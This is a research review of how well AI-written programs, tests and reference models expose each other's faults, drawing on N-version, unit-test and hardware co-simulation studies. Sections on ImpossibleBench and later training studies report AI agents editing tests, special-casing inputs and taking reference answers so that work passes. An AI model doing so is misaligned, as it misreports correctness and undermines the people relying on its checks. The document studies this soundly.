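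Most of the faulty versions got the same two conditions wrong. Both conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, so a program should find the smallest circle that contains the points. Many versions used the circumcircle instead, which passes through all three points and can be much larger. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. If the given radius is 6, a version with this mistake wrongly reports that the points don't fit.

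Ron and colleagues trace most of the failures to parts of the specification that are hard or ambiguous. The circle conditions are hard but not ambiguous. An ambiguity did cause a smaller fault in versions by Gemini 3.1 Pro. The specification leaves open whether a program should compare an angle with a limit or compare the rest of the full turn with a matching limit. The two comparisons are mathematically equivalent, but the prescribed comparison function allows for rounding, so they give different answers in borderline cases. A clearer specification would have prevented this fault but might not have prevented the one in the circle conditions.

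### What comparing two versions would catch

Ron and colleagues did not calculate how well a two-program comparison would have worked, but their published counts are detailed enough to do so. The 48 versions form 1,128 pairs:

| Failures in the pair | Number of pairs | What a comparison would expose |
|---|---|---|
| Neither version failed | 351 | nothing to expose |
| Only one version failed | 567 | every failure |
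| Both failed, on different sets of inputs | 89 | at least some failures |
| Both failed, on exactly the same inputs | 121 | nothing, if the wrong outputs match |

At least one version is faulty in 777 of the pairs. In 121 of those (about 16%), comparing the two versions would have revealed no fault on any of the million inputs. This assumes that versions gave the same wrong outputs whenever they failed together, which the published counts don't show. The assumption is plausible because the outputs are yes/no values, and two versions that fail on exactly the same inputs probably contain the same mistake. If some of the wrong outputs differed, fewer than 121 faulty pairs would go undetected.

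Nearly all of the 121 identical pairs come from one group. Twenty-one faulty versions can form exactly 121 such pairs only if 16 versions share one set of failing inputs and two others share another. The larger group failed on 419 inputs. The remaining counts fit if two more versions failed on those 419 inputs as well as on others, which would mean that 18 of the 48 versions shared these failures. Two hundred random tests usually miss a fault this rare, which explains how so many versions with the fault entered the experiment.

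On the same assumption, the average version failed on 387 inputs in a million and the average pair failed together on about 57, so a comparison would have exposed about 85% of a design's failures. One version, with 10,469 failures, accounts for 56% of the total, and most of its failures are easy to expose because no other version shares them. Without it, the average version failed on 173 inputs in a million and the average pair failed together on about 53, so a comparison would have exposed only about 70% of failures.

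An average pair of the students' programs failed together on about 13 inputs in a million. The AI-written programs were individually more reliable than the students' but less useful as checks on each other. One mistake accounts for almost all of that difference, so another specification could give a quite different result.

Using another language or agent made little difference. When both versions in a pair had failures, they failed on exactly the same inputs in 55% of pairs written in different languages and 63% of pairs written in the same language. The figures were 55% for pairs written by different agents and 65% for pairs written by the same agent. None of the 11 Codex versions failed, so any of them would have made a good reference, but nobody could have known this beforehand without a trusted source of answers.

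### Why voting helped less than the average suggests

Ron and colleagues also tested all 17,296 possible sets of three versions, with the majority deciding each answer. A single version failed 387 times on average, while a set of three failed 131 times. About 68% of the sets never failed, compared with 56% of the single versions. The researchers conclude that running several AI-written versions together is a useful engineering strategy.

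Much of the improvement comes from outvoting the one very unreliable version. If that version is excluded, single versions fail 173 times on average and sets of three fail about 123 times, again calculated from the published counts. Voting then removes 29% of failures instead of 66%.

Voting can't remove the circle fault when two of the three versions contain it. If 18 versions share the 419 failures, 5,406 sets contain at least two of them and fail on all 419 inputs. Another 46 sets fail because they contain both members of the smaller group. That leaves 11,844 sets with no failures, the number Ron and colleagues report.

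Their experiment used one specification and one program from each combination of agent, AI model and language, so a second run would probably give different counts. The specification has been public since the 1980s, so it or solutions to it may have been in the AI models' training data.

### Twelve AI models on 224 problems

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, July 2026) describes a second experiment with many more tasks. It gave twelve AI models 224 programming-contest problems to solve in Python, C++, Java, C and Rust, using three kinds of prompt: a plain request, a request to reason step by step, and a request for an unconventional solution. Each AI model wrote five programs for every combination of problem, language and kind of prompt.

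The researchers started with 1,651 problems and dropped those that were too easy or too hard for most of the existing AI-written solutions, and those with short reference solutions. Each remaining problem had ten ordinary tests and about 21 edge cases, such as the largest input allowed. The researchers also excluded the 41% of programs that failed any of three basic tests.

For each pair of faulty programs, Nogueira and colleagues compared the number of tests that both failed with the number expected by chance. If one program fails four of ten tests and another fails five, they would share two failures on average by chance (4 × 5 / 10). About 66% of pairs shared significantly more failures than expected by chance on ordinary tests, and 72% did on edge cases. The average excess was 2.0 standard deviations on ordinary tests and 3.4 on edge cases. Agreement between programs is therefore less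 informative on edge cases, where a design is most likely to be wrong.

The chance calculation assumes that all tests within a category are equally hard. Part of the excess therefore comes from some tests being harder than others, the effect Eckhardt and Lee described, rather than from tendencies the AI models share. Shared failures are equally harmful to someone relying on the comparison in either case.

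To measure what this costs, Nogueira and colleagues simulated voting and defined redundancy effectiveness, the share of the possible gain that voting achieves:

redundancy effectiveness = (reliability with voting − average reliability of one program) / (reliability with voting if failures were independent − average reliability of one program)

A set of programs counts as reliable on a problem only if the majority passes every test. Suppose single programs succeed 80% of the time and voting among three raises this to 84%, but would have raised it to 90% if the programs failed independently. Voting has gained four of the ten points expected under independence, so its redundancy effectiveness is 0.4.

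In the experiment, voting among three programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.90, with a redundancy effectiveness of 0.43. With five programs, reliability was 0.91 and effectiveness 0.44, so the extra programs hardly increased the share of the possible gain. The results for three programs depended mainly on whether they came from the same AI model:

| What the three programs have in common | Effectiveness if all three share it | Effectiveness if at least one differs |
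|---|---|---|
| AI model | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Programming language | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Kind of prompt | 0.41 | 0.44 |

For all twelve AI models, redundancy effectiveness was higher when a model's programs were combined with other models' programs than with more of its own. Asking for an unconventional solution had almost no effect on which tests the program failed.

Combining AI models still did not beat using the best one alone. The most reliable combination, GPT-4.1-mini with GPT-OSS, had a reliability of 0.97, while GPT-OSS alone had 0.98. This is a sound argument against voting with a weaker partner, but it applies less to co-simulation, where a weaker reference can raise more false alarms but can't outvote a correct design.

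### From shared failures to escapes

Nogueira and colleagues recorded whether two programs failed the same test, but not whether they gave the same wrong answer. A comparison would have caught some of the shared failures. On one problem, many programs used a slow method and ran out of time on the same large inputs. On another, many crashed because they reserved too much memory. A testbench with a time-out would flag both kinds of failure, even if the design and the reference failed together.

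Programs that share a misunderstanding don't always fail on the same inputs either. Nogueira and colleagues examined about 650 faulty programs by hand. One problem asked whether certain values on a grid were connected, and 34 faulty programs for it failed in 16 different patterns. Most made the same underlying mistake of relying on overall quantities, such as the size of the grid, and ignoring where the values lay. The researchers see this as an illusion of diversity. In co-simulation, though, comparing two programs with the same misconception can still reveal a fault if the misconception makes them fail on different inputs.

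Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, measured escapes more directly by comparing the programs' outputs. They had GPT-4o write several programs for each short Python task in two benchmarks, ran the programs on 1,000 generated inputs, and used a reference solution to find the tasks with errors. Comparing two programs per task revealed 40% of the tasks with errors in one benchmark and 33% in the other. On the remaining tasks with errors, the programs gave wrong answers but the comparison found no difference between them.

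The detection rate rose to about 70% with ten programs per task and to about 80% with fifty. It also depended on temperature, a setting that controls how often an AI model chooses less likely words. With ten programs, raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 increased detection from 54% to 81% on one benchmark and from 56% to 76% on the other. These figures come from an older AI model and very small tasks. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that some apparent errors may come from ambiguous task descriptions or faulty reference solutions.

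Using several AI models makes it more likely that one is right, but they can still agree on a wrong answer. In *Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair* (Vallecillos-Ruiz, Hort and Moonen, 2025), ten small AI models wrote and repaired code. Together they could solve up to 83% more problems than the best model alone. But when the researchers selected the programs that most resembled the others, they often picked a common wrong solution, an effect they call the popularity trap. They compared the text and structure of the programs rather than their outputs, so this is only indirect evidence about co-simulation.

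### Pairing AI-written programs with human ones

If AI models tend to make the same mistakes, a human-written reference may catch more of them than an AI-written one. Almeida, Gashi and colleagues tested this in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (2026), using three contest problems for which people had submitted thousands of programs before AI models were in common use. Fourteen AI models wrote new programs for the same problems in C, C++, Java and Pascal.

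The researchers counted a pair as failing only when both programs failed the same test. They then divided the average failure rate of a single program by the average failure rate of a pair. If single programs fail on one test in 10,000 and failures are independent, the pair is 10,000 times better. The table shows the results for two of the problems:

| Problem | Failure rate of a single program | Two human programs | Two AI-written programs | One of each | If independent |
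|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3n+1 | 1 in 10,000 | 168 times better | 3,345 | 6,342 | 10,000 |
| Factovisors | 1 in 100,000 | 212 times better | 119 | 407 | 100,000 |

Mixed pairs did best on both problems. On 3n+1, some groups of mixed pairs even failed together less often than independent programs would, a rare case of the negative correlation that Littlewood and Miller's formula allows. However, the exact multiples depend on only a few remaining faults, because Almeida and colleagues reached such low failure rates by removing the least reliable programs until most of those left were flawless.

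The 3n+1 problem shows why mixing human and AI programs can help. Each program receives two numbers and must answer a question about all the numbers between them. On 3,725 of the 5,000 tests, human programs failed about 43% of the time and programs from commercial AI models about 2.5%. The first number is larger than the second in exactly 3,725 tests, which suggests that many people assumed the smaller number would come first. Programs from smaller AI models that run on a user's own hardware also often failed these tests.

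The AI models did worse on the third problem, which asks for the prime factors of a factorial. Human programs rarely failed more than a fifth of the time on any test, but programs from commercial AI models did so on 98 of the 99 tests. Almeida and colleagues suspect that the AI models got details such as the exact output format wrong. If so, two AI-written programs could agree on the same wrong format, whereas a correct human program would disagree with both on the first test.

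Changing the language had a larger effect here than in the other two experiments, at least on 3n+1. At a failure rate of one in 20,000, pairing AI-written C++ with AI-written Java gave an improvement of about 44,000 times, compared with 193 times for human-written programs in the same two languages. On Factovisors, at a failure rate of one in 10,000, the human-written pair gave the larger improvement, 817 times compared with 349. With three small problems, it's hard to tell whether language matters in general or only happened to matter for a few particular faults.

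### Do stronger AI models make more similar mistakes?

Nogueira and colleagues did not test the largest AI models available, partly because of cost. How their results apply to stronger models depends on whether mistakes become more or less alike as models improve, and the evidence on that conflicts.

Two large studies found that stronger AI models make more similar mistakes on multiple-choice questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested 71 AI models on questions with one right and three wrong options. When two of them were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. More accurate AI models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues,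 2025) found the same trend across 130 AI models after adjusting for accuracy, and question difficulty explained little of it.

The pattern extends to more recent AI models. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (Kuai, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 of them for shared errors beyond what question difficulty would predict. It found such errors within model families and also between GPT-5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which come from three different companies. The researchers think similar training could explain this, but their method can't establish the cause.

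Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite on contest problems. Weaker AI models failed the same tests as one another, while stronger ones had more distinctive failures. Failures by Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-Coder-v2 overlapped by 2.4 standard deviations more than expected, compared with only 0.8 for GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The researchers attribute this to stronger models avoiding the simple errors that the others have in common. Programs by the same strong model still tended to fail together, especially on edge cases.

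*Sixteen models, fewer than two voices* (2026) compared larger and smaller AI models from the same families on questions without a single right answer, and found no consistent difference in how far they departed from the consensus. The smaller model departed further in two of the four comparisons, and the larger one did in the other two.

These studies measure different things, which may explain part of the conflict. A multiple-choice question has only a few wrong answers, while a program can produce a vast number of wrong outputs. Errors in the answer key could also make accurate AI models seem to make the same mistakes, because they would all choose the true answer and be marked wrong. The contest problem results are more relevant to code, but they come from weaker AI models and count shared failures instead of matching wrong outputs.

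Undetected failures can become rarer even if mistakes become more alike. Suppose a design and its reference model each fail on one input in 1,000 and share a tenth of their failures, so both fail on one input in 10,000. If better AI models reduce each program's failure rate to one in 10,000 but the programs now share half of their failures, both fail on one input in 20,000. The design fails a tenth as often, but the comparison catches only half of its failures, down from nine in ten.

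## What happens when the checker is written with knowledge of the code?

Separately written programs can share errors even when neither author has seen the other's work. Reading the code before writing its checker is a more direct cause of shared errors. Coding agents often write a function and then write tests for it in the same conversation, with the function still in view.

Information can pass between code and checker in three ways. The checker's author can copy the code's behaviour into the expected values, someone can edit the checker until the code passes, or the code can take its answers from the checker instead of computing them. Any of these can make the code and checker agree whether or not the code is correct.

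### How a wrong output becomes an expected value

Suppose a developer asks an AI model to write tests for the capped adder whose designer wrote `sum > 256` instead of `sum > 255`.

1. The AI model reads the code, notices the comparison with 256, and picks 128 + 128 as an input worth testing.
2. It now needs an expected value. The specification gives 255, but following the code line by line gives 0, and the AI model may simply write 0.
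3. If it writes 255 instead, the test fails. Many test-writing tools assume that the code is right, so they ask the AI model to repair the test or they discard it.
4. The AI model changes 255 to 0. The test passes and joins the project's test suite.
5. Months later, an engineer corrects the condition. The adder now gives 255, the test fails, and the engineer has to work out whether the correction or the test is wrong.

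The wrong value can therefore come from reading the code (step 2) or from the rule that a test must pass (steps 3 and 4). Two studies from the University of Luxembourg, which share a co-author, help separate these causes. One measured the effect of reading the code without requiring the tests to pass, and the other included that requirement.

### Tests written with and without the code in view

In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) collected faulty Python programs that AI models had written for tasks in three public benchmarks. The tasks ranged from short exercises to programs that call external libraries. They kept programs that ran but gave wrong outputs, dropped those that failed more than half of the benchmark's own tests, and chose the hardest remaining fault for each task.

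Five AI models then wrote tests for these programs. They could repair tests that didn't compile, but they didn't have to make the tests pass. A test detected a fault if it failed on the faulty program and passed on the benchmark's correct solution.

When the AI models saw only the task description, their tests detected about 25% of the faults. When they wrote the tests after the faulty code, detection fell to about 14%. To imitate a session with a coding agent, the researchers gave each AI model a conversation in which it had apparently just written the faulty program, followed by a request for tests. They also tried a fresh conversation containing both the description and the code. Detection fell for every AI model in both cases:

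| AI model | Loss with description and code in a fresh conversation | Loss with the code earlier in the same conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.1 points | 10.6 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 15.2 | 13.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 18.2 | 17.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 12.9 | 13.6 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 10.7 | 7.9 |

Tests that the AI models wrote from both the description and the code detected only 1.9 percentage points more faults than tests written from the code alone, a difference that was not statistically significant. The models seem to have relied mainly on the code when it conflicted with the description.

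Asking for more careful thought did not solve the problem. The researchers showed the AI models the code and told them to summarise it first, to reason step by step, or to check their own tests afterwards. With each method, the fault detection rate was on average 13 to 16 points lower than with a plain request based on the description alone. On one benchmark, even deliberately weakened descriptions led to better tests than the full description together with the code.

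The faulty programs and the AI models were the same in each comparison, so similar training cannot explain the drop from 25% to 14%. Similar training may help explain why even tests written without seeing the code missed three quarters of the faults, although some of those tests never triggered the fault. Hiding the code removes only one source of shared error. The exact rates apply only to short programs with faults chosen because they were hard to find.

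### Wrong expectations that last

Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, studied such tests in larger projects. A regression test records what a program does now, so that developers notice if a later change breaks it. It works well if the program is correct when someone writes the test.

The researchers took 145 pull requests that developers had merged into SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, three widely used Python libraries. They made mutants of the new code and kept those that the project's own tests missed but an AI-written test could expose. For each mutant, Claude Haiku 4.5 received the old code, the faulty new code and the differences between them. It had up to six rounds to write a test that passed and exercised the changed lines. The researchers then ran the test on both the faulty code and the original:

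| Result of the test | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes on the faulty code, fails on the original | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Fails on the faulty code, passes on the original | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Passes on both | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Fails on both | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

Tests in the first row enforce the fault because they fail when the code is corrected. In one SciPy example, the injected fault reversed a check for a missing optimiser, so a call with the default settings raised an error, and the AI-written test passed only if the call raised that error.

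Tests in the second row reveal the fault, but most test-writing tools would have discarded them because they still failed after the six rounds. Charoosaei and colleagues kept them for the study. The usual rule is to accept only tests that pass on the code they were written for, and such tests can't reveal a fault already in that code. The researchers note that they cannot tell how much of the gap between the first two rows comes from this rule and how much from reading the code. Older tools that don't use AI models, such as EvoSuite, also record a program's current output as the expected value.

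Charoosaei and colleagues then put each fault into later versions of the project and reran the test that enforced it. They followed 2,480 pairs of fault and test through up to 49 later pull requests. Depending on the project, 83% to 91% of the tests still enforced their fault at the end. Nearly all the rest could no longer be followed because developers had rewritten the faulty lines, and only seven came to reveal their fault.

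After a later change, the projects' own tests exposed the fault for 36% of the pairs in SciPy, but only 6% in Qiskit and 8% in pandas. The researchers also simulated a project that keeps merging faults along with the tests that enforce them. Up to 24 faults were present at once, and they rarely affected one another's tests. At the end of the simulation, AI-written tests still enforced 83% to 92% of the faults.

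Real faults may behave differently from mutants, and a stronger AI model might question the code more often. The rates varied widely between pull requests, and the researchers' margin of error puts SciPy's 16.9% between about 8% and 26%. But in all three projects, tests that enforced a fault clearly outnumbered those that revealed one.

### Changing the tests until the code passes

An agent that can edit the tests can also turn a failure into a pass by making the tests accept the fault, and it may do so without telling anyone. Engineers sometimes make the same kind of change openly. Moussa and colleagues, for example, made their reference imitate a known fault in Vortex so that testing could continue.

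*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often agents do this by giving them tasks they could not complete honestly. The researchers altered tests from two coding benchmarks to contradict the specification, then told the agents to follow the specification and leave the tests alone. For example, the specification might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers while a test requires the function to reject 7. An agent can pass only by tampering with the check or by special-casing 7, which means writing code that handles that input separately.

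On realistic tasks involving several files, GPT-5 passed 76% of the time when the researchers changed one expected value, and 54% when they added a test that contradicted an existing one. On short, single-file tasks with one changed value, it passed only 2.9% of the time. When Claude models and Qwen3-Coder passed the multi-file tasks with contradictory tests, they usually did so by editing the tests. OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods, including special-casing.

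These figures don't measure how often agents cheat in ordinary work, where most tests are right, or how often the resulting code was wrong. An agent that corrected the altered test and wrote a correct function still counted as cheating, because it had disobeyed the instruction.

Zhong and colleagues found that the rate depended heavily on how they set up the task:

- On short tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose instruction and 1% under one that told it to stop and report faulty tests. The strict instruction still left o3 at 33%. On the larger tasks, stricter wording helped GPT-5 much less, reducing its rate from 66% to 54%.
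- An option to hand the task to a human reduced GPT-5's rate on the larger tasks from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%. It had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.
- Making the tests read-only stopped agents from editing them but not from special-casing them.
- Hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost zero, but the agents also solved fewer ordinary tasks.

Co-simulation makes special-casing harder because the testbench can generate new random inputs, which leaves the agent no fixed list of answers to hard-code. It doesn't help if the agent can change the reference or the comparison. The same problem arises when an AI model repairs a hardware design and its reference together.

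Evidence from real projects is more reassuring. According to *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026), 23% of coding agents' commits (saved sets of changes) add or modify test files, compared with 13% of other commits. But Milanese and colleagues separated additions from other changes in merged pull requests and found that agents mainly add tests. Compared with human-authored pull requests of the same size in the same project, agent-supported ones had about 0.7 times the odds of modifying existing tests and 0.5 to 0.8 times the odds of deleting tests. These counts leave out tampering that a reviewer caught before the merge, and they don't separate weakened tests from tests that needed updating.

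Leaving old tests alone can be a mistake too. Milanese and colleagues cite a benchmark in which three coding agents repaired failing tests but did worst on tests that still passed without checking the program's updated behaviour. Because these tests hadn't failed, the agents had no signal to look at them.

### Is cheating becoming less common?

Training can make cheating more common, because developers often reward AI models for passing automatic checks. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained small AI models on a task whose checker could be tampered with, then tested them on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's cheating rate on HumanEval rose from 4% before training to 41% afterwards. The model had learned to override the checker in training, but on HumanEval it cheated differently, by writing the answers to visible tests into its code. *Towards Understanding Specification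 Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) also found that reward-based training in reasoning substantially increased such behaviour across coding and other tasks. Every leading AI model tested did it to some extent, Grok 4 most often and Claude models least.

Newer Anthropic models show lower rates of cheating. Zhong and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7, while OpenAI's models improved less between versions. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of a separate set of impossible coding problems, compared with 45.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. When the prompt discouraged cheating, the rates were 20.0% for Mythos Preview and 37.5% for Opus 4.6.

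Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) report in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* that AI agents have also obtained passing results from reference answers without doing the work themselves. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, this kind of cheating succeeded in about 0.06% of Mythos 5.1's attempts at coding tasks during training, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier Claude models. However, on the tasks that Mythos 5.1 shared with recent models, Anthropic's classifier flagged an attempt to cheat in roughly 20% to 28% of cases for every model. The low success rate may therefore be due in good part to how well the tasks protected their answers.

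The figures from impossible problems can't be compared with those from training, and neither set measures how often the models cheat in everyday use. They do suggest that Anthropic's newer AI models cheat less under these conditions, though they still cheat.

### Using the code to choose inputs

A good argument for letting the checker's author read the code is that a program's weak points often lie in details that aren't in the specification. For instance, the Pentium used a 2,048-entry table for division, which is not part of the rules of division. A tester who knew about the table could have aimed tests at its entries, but one who knew only the rules had little reason to choose one pair of numbers over another.

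Whether knowledge of the code helps depends on which part of the test it influences. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (Chu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) divides a test into a prefix, which sets up the program and gives it inputs, and an oracle, which states the expected behaviour. Reading the code can improve the prefix, where a poorly chosen input only wastes a test. A wrong expected value in the oracle is more serious because it can make a wrong output look right on the very inputs that trigger the fault.

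The results from Konstantinou and colleagues fit this distinction. Tests written from the description alone detected the most faults, even though they often triggered the fewest. Tests written with the code in view triggered more faults but accepted the wrong outputs. Line coverage did not reveal this problem, because it was above 95% for most of the AI models with or without the code. Writing more tests did not compensate for it. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests when it saw the code and checked its own work, compared with 4,374 from the description alone, but the smaller set detected more faults.

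Co-simulation separates choosing the inputs from computing the expected values. Whoever writes the stimulus generator can use anything they know about the design, because the reference model computes the expected value for every input. In an ordinary test, the same person usually writes the input and the expected value, so knowledge of the code can influence both.

*Understanding LLM-Driven Test Oracle Generation* (Bodicoat, Jahangirova and Terragni, 2025) seems to show the opposite. The researchers took tests that exposed 36 real bugs in Java projects, removed the expected results, and asked two older AI models to supply them. Given only the rest of the test, the models wrote a correct check in about 41% of attempts. Adding the faulty method (a single function) made no difference, but adding the whole faulty class (the larger unit of code containing it) raised the figure to about 54%.

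Much of that gain came from more checks compiling. When the AI models saw the class's code, 76% of their checks compiled, compared with 49% when they didn't. Among the checks that compiled, the share that were correct fell from about 83% without the code to 70% with it, calculated from the published averages. The additional checks may have been for harder bugs, so the fall doesn't prove that the faulty code misled the AI models.

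The AI models in that study also had no separate specification, and code can contain part of one. In an example from Bodicoat and colleagues, a faulty function makes a "deep copy", according to the comment above it, so later changes to the original should not affect the copy. The function doesn't do this, but an AI model can still work out the right answer from the comment. The result therefore doesn't contradict Konstantinou and colleagues, who compared the code with a proper task description.

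Writing good tests from a specification alone is difficult too. *TestSuiteBench* (2026) evaluated six coding agents and found that they can implement specifications they cannot test. A checker's author needs some information about the code, such as its function names and the format of its inputs and outputs, but a description of the interface can provide this without the code that computes the results.

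## How well does the check work when AI writes both the design and its reference?

An AI model that writes a reference without seeing the design can't copy the design's wrong outputs, but it may still make the same mistakes as the AI model that wrote the design. Several research groups have built hardware design systems in which AI models write both the design and the reference. The groups test these systems on tasks with a trusted answer to see how often a wrong design matches an AI-written reference.

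### Two agents that can't see each other's code

Yu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *ChipMATE*, imitated the two teams of a chip company with two AI agents. One agent writes the design in Verilog, the other writes a reference in Python, and neither sees the other's code. For each task:

1. Both agents receive the same written description and a fixed list of the circuit's inputs and outputs. Each agent writes three versions.
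2. The system runs the design and the reference on 1,000 random inputs and compares their outputs at every clock tick.
3. If the outputs differ, each agent receives a description of the mismatch. The prompt tells the Verilog agent that either its own code or the Python agent's is wrong, and that it should change its code only if it thinks the fault lies there.
4. The process continues until the outputs match or the agents have had three rounds.

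At first, the system kept every change the agents made. That version produced a correct design 11.6 to 14.3 percentage points less often than a single agent on VerilogEval v2, a set of 156 small circuit exercises.

The capped adder from earlier sections shows how a repair can break correct code. Suppose the design correctly caps 200 + 100 at 255, while the reference wrongly drops the ninth bit and gives 44. Each agent sees the mismatch and may conclude that its own code is wrong. If both then switch to the other's behavior, they fix the reference but break the design. The outputs still differ, so the agents keep changing code that may already have been correct.

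Yu and colleagues therefore made the system keep a change only if it raises the match rate, the share of outputs on which the two programs agree. Otherwise, the system restores the last accepted version. With this rule, the pair of agents scored 4.3 to 4.4 points higher than a single agent. After further training as a team, the larger of two systems solved 80.1% of the exercises with its first submitted design, compared with 75.3% for its Verilog agent alone.

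### Rewarding agreement and correctness

The new rule can't detect when both programs give the same wrong answer. In the adder example, if only the Verilog agent changes its code, both programs give 44, the match rate rises to 100%, and the system accepts a change that broke a correct design. The rule still helps because most new mistakes make the two programs differ, so the match rate falls and the system discards the change.

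Training can discourage agents from agreeing on wrong answers, because trusted answers are available at that stage. Yu and colleagues combined three rewards:

- The main reward depends on the correctness of each agent's own code and has a weight of 10.
- A reward for agreement has a weight of 0.5. The agents receive it even if they agree on a wrong answer.
- A bonus for resolving a mismatch has a weight of 0.2. The agents receive it only if both programs now give the correct output.

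An agent therefore gains much more from writing correct code than from matching its partner. After training, only what the agents have learned stops them from settling on a wrong answer.

The agents are also less independent than two human teams might be. Both started as the same AI model, Qwen3.5, and most of their training examples came from the same collection of Verilog designs. More than half of the Python agent's examples were Verilog designs that a program had translated directly into Python. This may have taught the agent to write references that closely resemble hardware designs.

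Yu and colleagues report how often the final design was correct, but not how often a wrong design matched its reference. The improvement over a single agent shows that the comparison helps repair designs, but we can't tell from it how much to trust a match.

### One agent that writes both

In *BEHAVE* (Wu, Gokmen and colleagues, 2026), a single agent writes the design, the reference and a testbench, runs them, and revises them over as many as 60 turns. An evaluation program then tests the design and the reference separately against a trusted reference that the agent never sees.

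The trusted references in BEHAVE are untimed, unlike ChipMATE's. For a circuit that divides 32-bit numbers, a ChipMATE reference kept a counter and partial results from one clock tick to the next, as the hardware would. The BEHAVE reference completed the division in one call.

The table shows how often five AI models got each program right on VerilogEval v2 and on BEHAVE-Eval, a harder set of 60 tasks adapted from real software. The last column shows how much of the design's code the agent's own testbench exercised on BEHAVE-Eval.

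| AI model | VerilogEval v2: design / reference | BEHAVE-Eval: design / reference | Line coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 99.4% / 99.4% | 85.0% / 90.0% | 95.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 96.8% / 96.2% | 88.3% / 83.3% | 90.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 94.2% / 94.9% | 68.3% / 73.3% | 89.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 92.3% / 92.3% | 68.3% / 65.0% | 60.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92.9% / 89.1% | 36.7% / 70.0% | 48.1% |

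GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash were the strongest AI models in this comparison, which did not include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1. Wu and colleagues used those two in a separate experiment on chip area and speed.

An agent with a good reference may still miss faults in its design. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed to produce a correct design on 38 of the 60 tasks, but failed to produce a correct reference on only 18, so on at least 20 tasks it had a correct reference but did not submit a correct design. Its testbenches exercised less than half of the design's code on average, so some faults may have gone untested. In other cases the agent may have seen a mismatch and been unable to fix it, or submitted no working design.

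### How often both programs fail

For a smaller AI model, Qwen3.8-27B, Wu and colleagues also published how many BEHAVE-Eval tasks both the design and the reference passed. After training, each passed 45 of the 60 tasks, and both passed the same 44. One task had only a correct design, one had only a correct reference, and 14 had neither.

If the design and the reference had failed independently, both would have failed on about 15/60 × 15/60 × 60 = 3.75 tasks. The same calculation works for two other versions of the AI model:

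| Version of Qwen3.8-27B | Failed designs | Failed references | Both failed | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27 | 26 | 24 | 11.7 |
| Trained on a fixed set of 540 tasks | 16 | 17 | 15 | 4.5 |
| Trained on 60 tasks, plus 100 it found and adapted itself | 15 | 15 | 14 | 3.75 |

In the last row, only one of the 15 failed designs came with a correct reference. Training reduced joint failures from 24 to 14, but the ratio of actual joint failures to the number expected if designs and references failed independently rose from about two to almost four. The remaining failures may be concentrated on the hardest tasks.

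Based on these figures, anywhere from zero to 14 wrong designs could have passed the check. A program fails a task if it gives even one wrong output, so the design and the reference may have failed on different inputs or given different wrong answers. The evaluation also counts missing programs and programs that don't run as failures, and neither kind could produce a false match.

They also don't show that using one agent for both programs caused the overlap. Eckhardt and Lee proved that differences in difficulty can make even separately written programs fail together. Pairing each design with a reference from a separate attempt would help show how much of the overlap comes from difficulty alone.

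The agent also developed the design and the reference together and used mismatches to revise them. This can correct both programs or make both wrong in the same way. Either outcome reduces the number of tasks on which only one program is right. When both are wrong after such revision, they may be more likely to give the same wrong outputs than if they had been written separately, but the published counts can't confirm this.

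### Separate contexts

When preparing their benchmark tasks, Wu and colleagues had two AI agents each write a reference. The first agent wrote a specification and a reference from existing software. The second, working in a separate context, wrote its reference from the specification and a public description of the interface, without seeing the original software or the first reference. The evaluation program then compared the two.

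Across 921 tasks, including adapted versions of three older benchmarks, the comparison led to revisions of only six. A review by an AI agent then led to revisions of 14 tasks, and human reviewers asked for revisions of 30, all of which had already gone through the comparison. The researchers explain that agreement was not enough because the implementations "may share a misunderstanding".

Not all of these 30 were cases of two programs making the same mistake. In seven, a reference or an accompanying hardware design did not match the specification. In 14, the main problem was the description of the interface or of what the circuit had to remember, such as the order of the output bits or the behaviour after a reset. The reviewers had to revise only about 3% of the tasks, so they noticed no problem in most of them.

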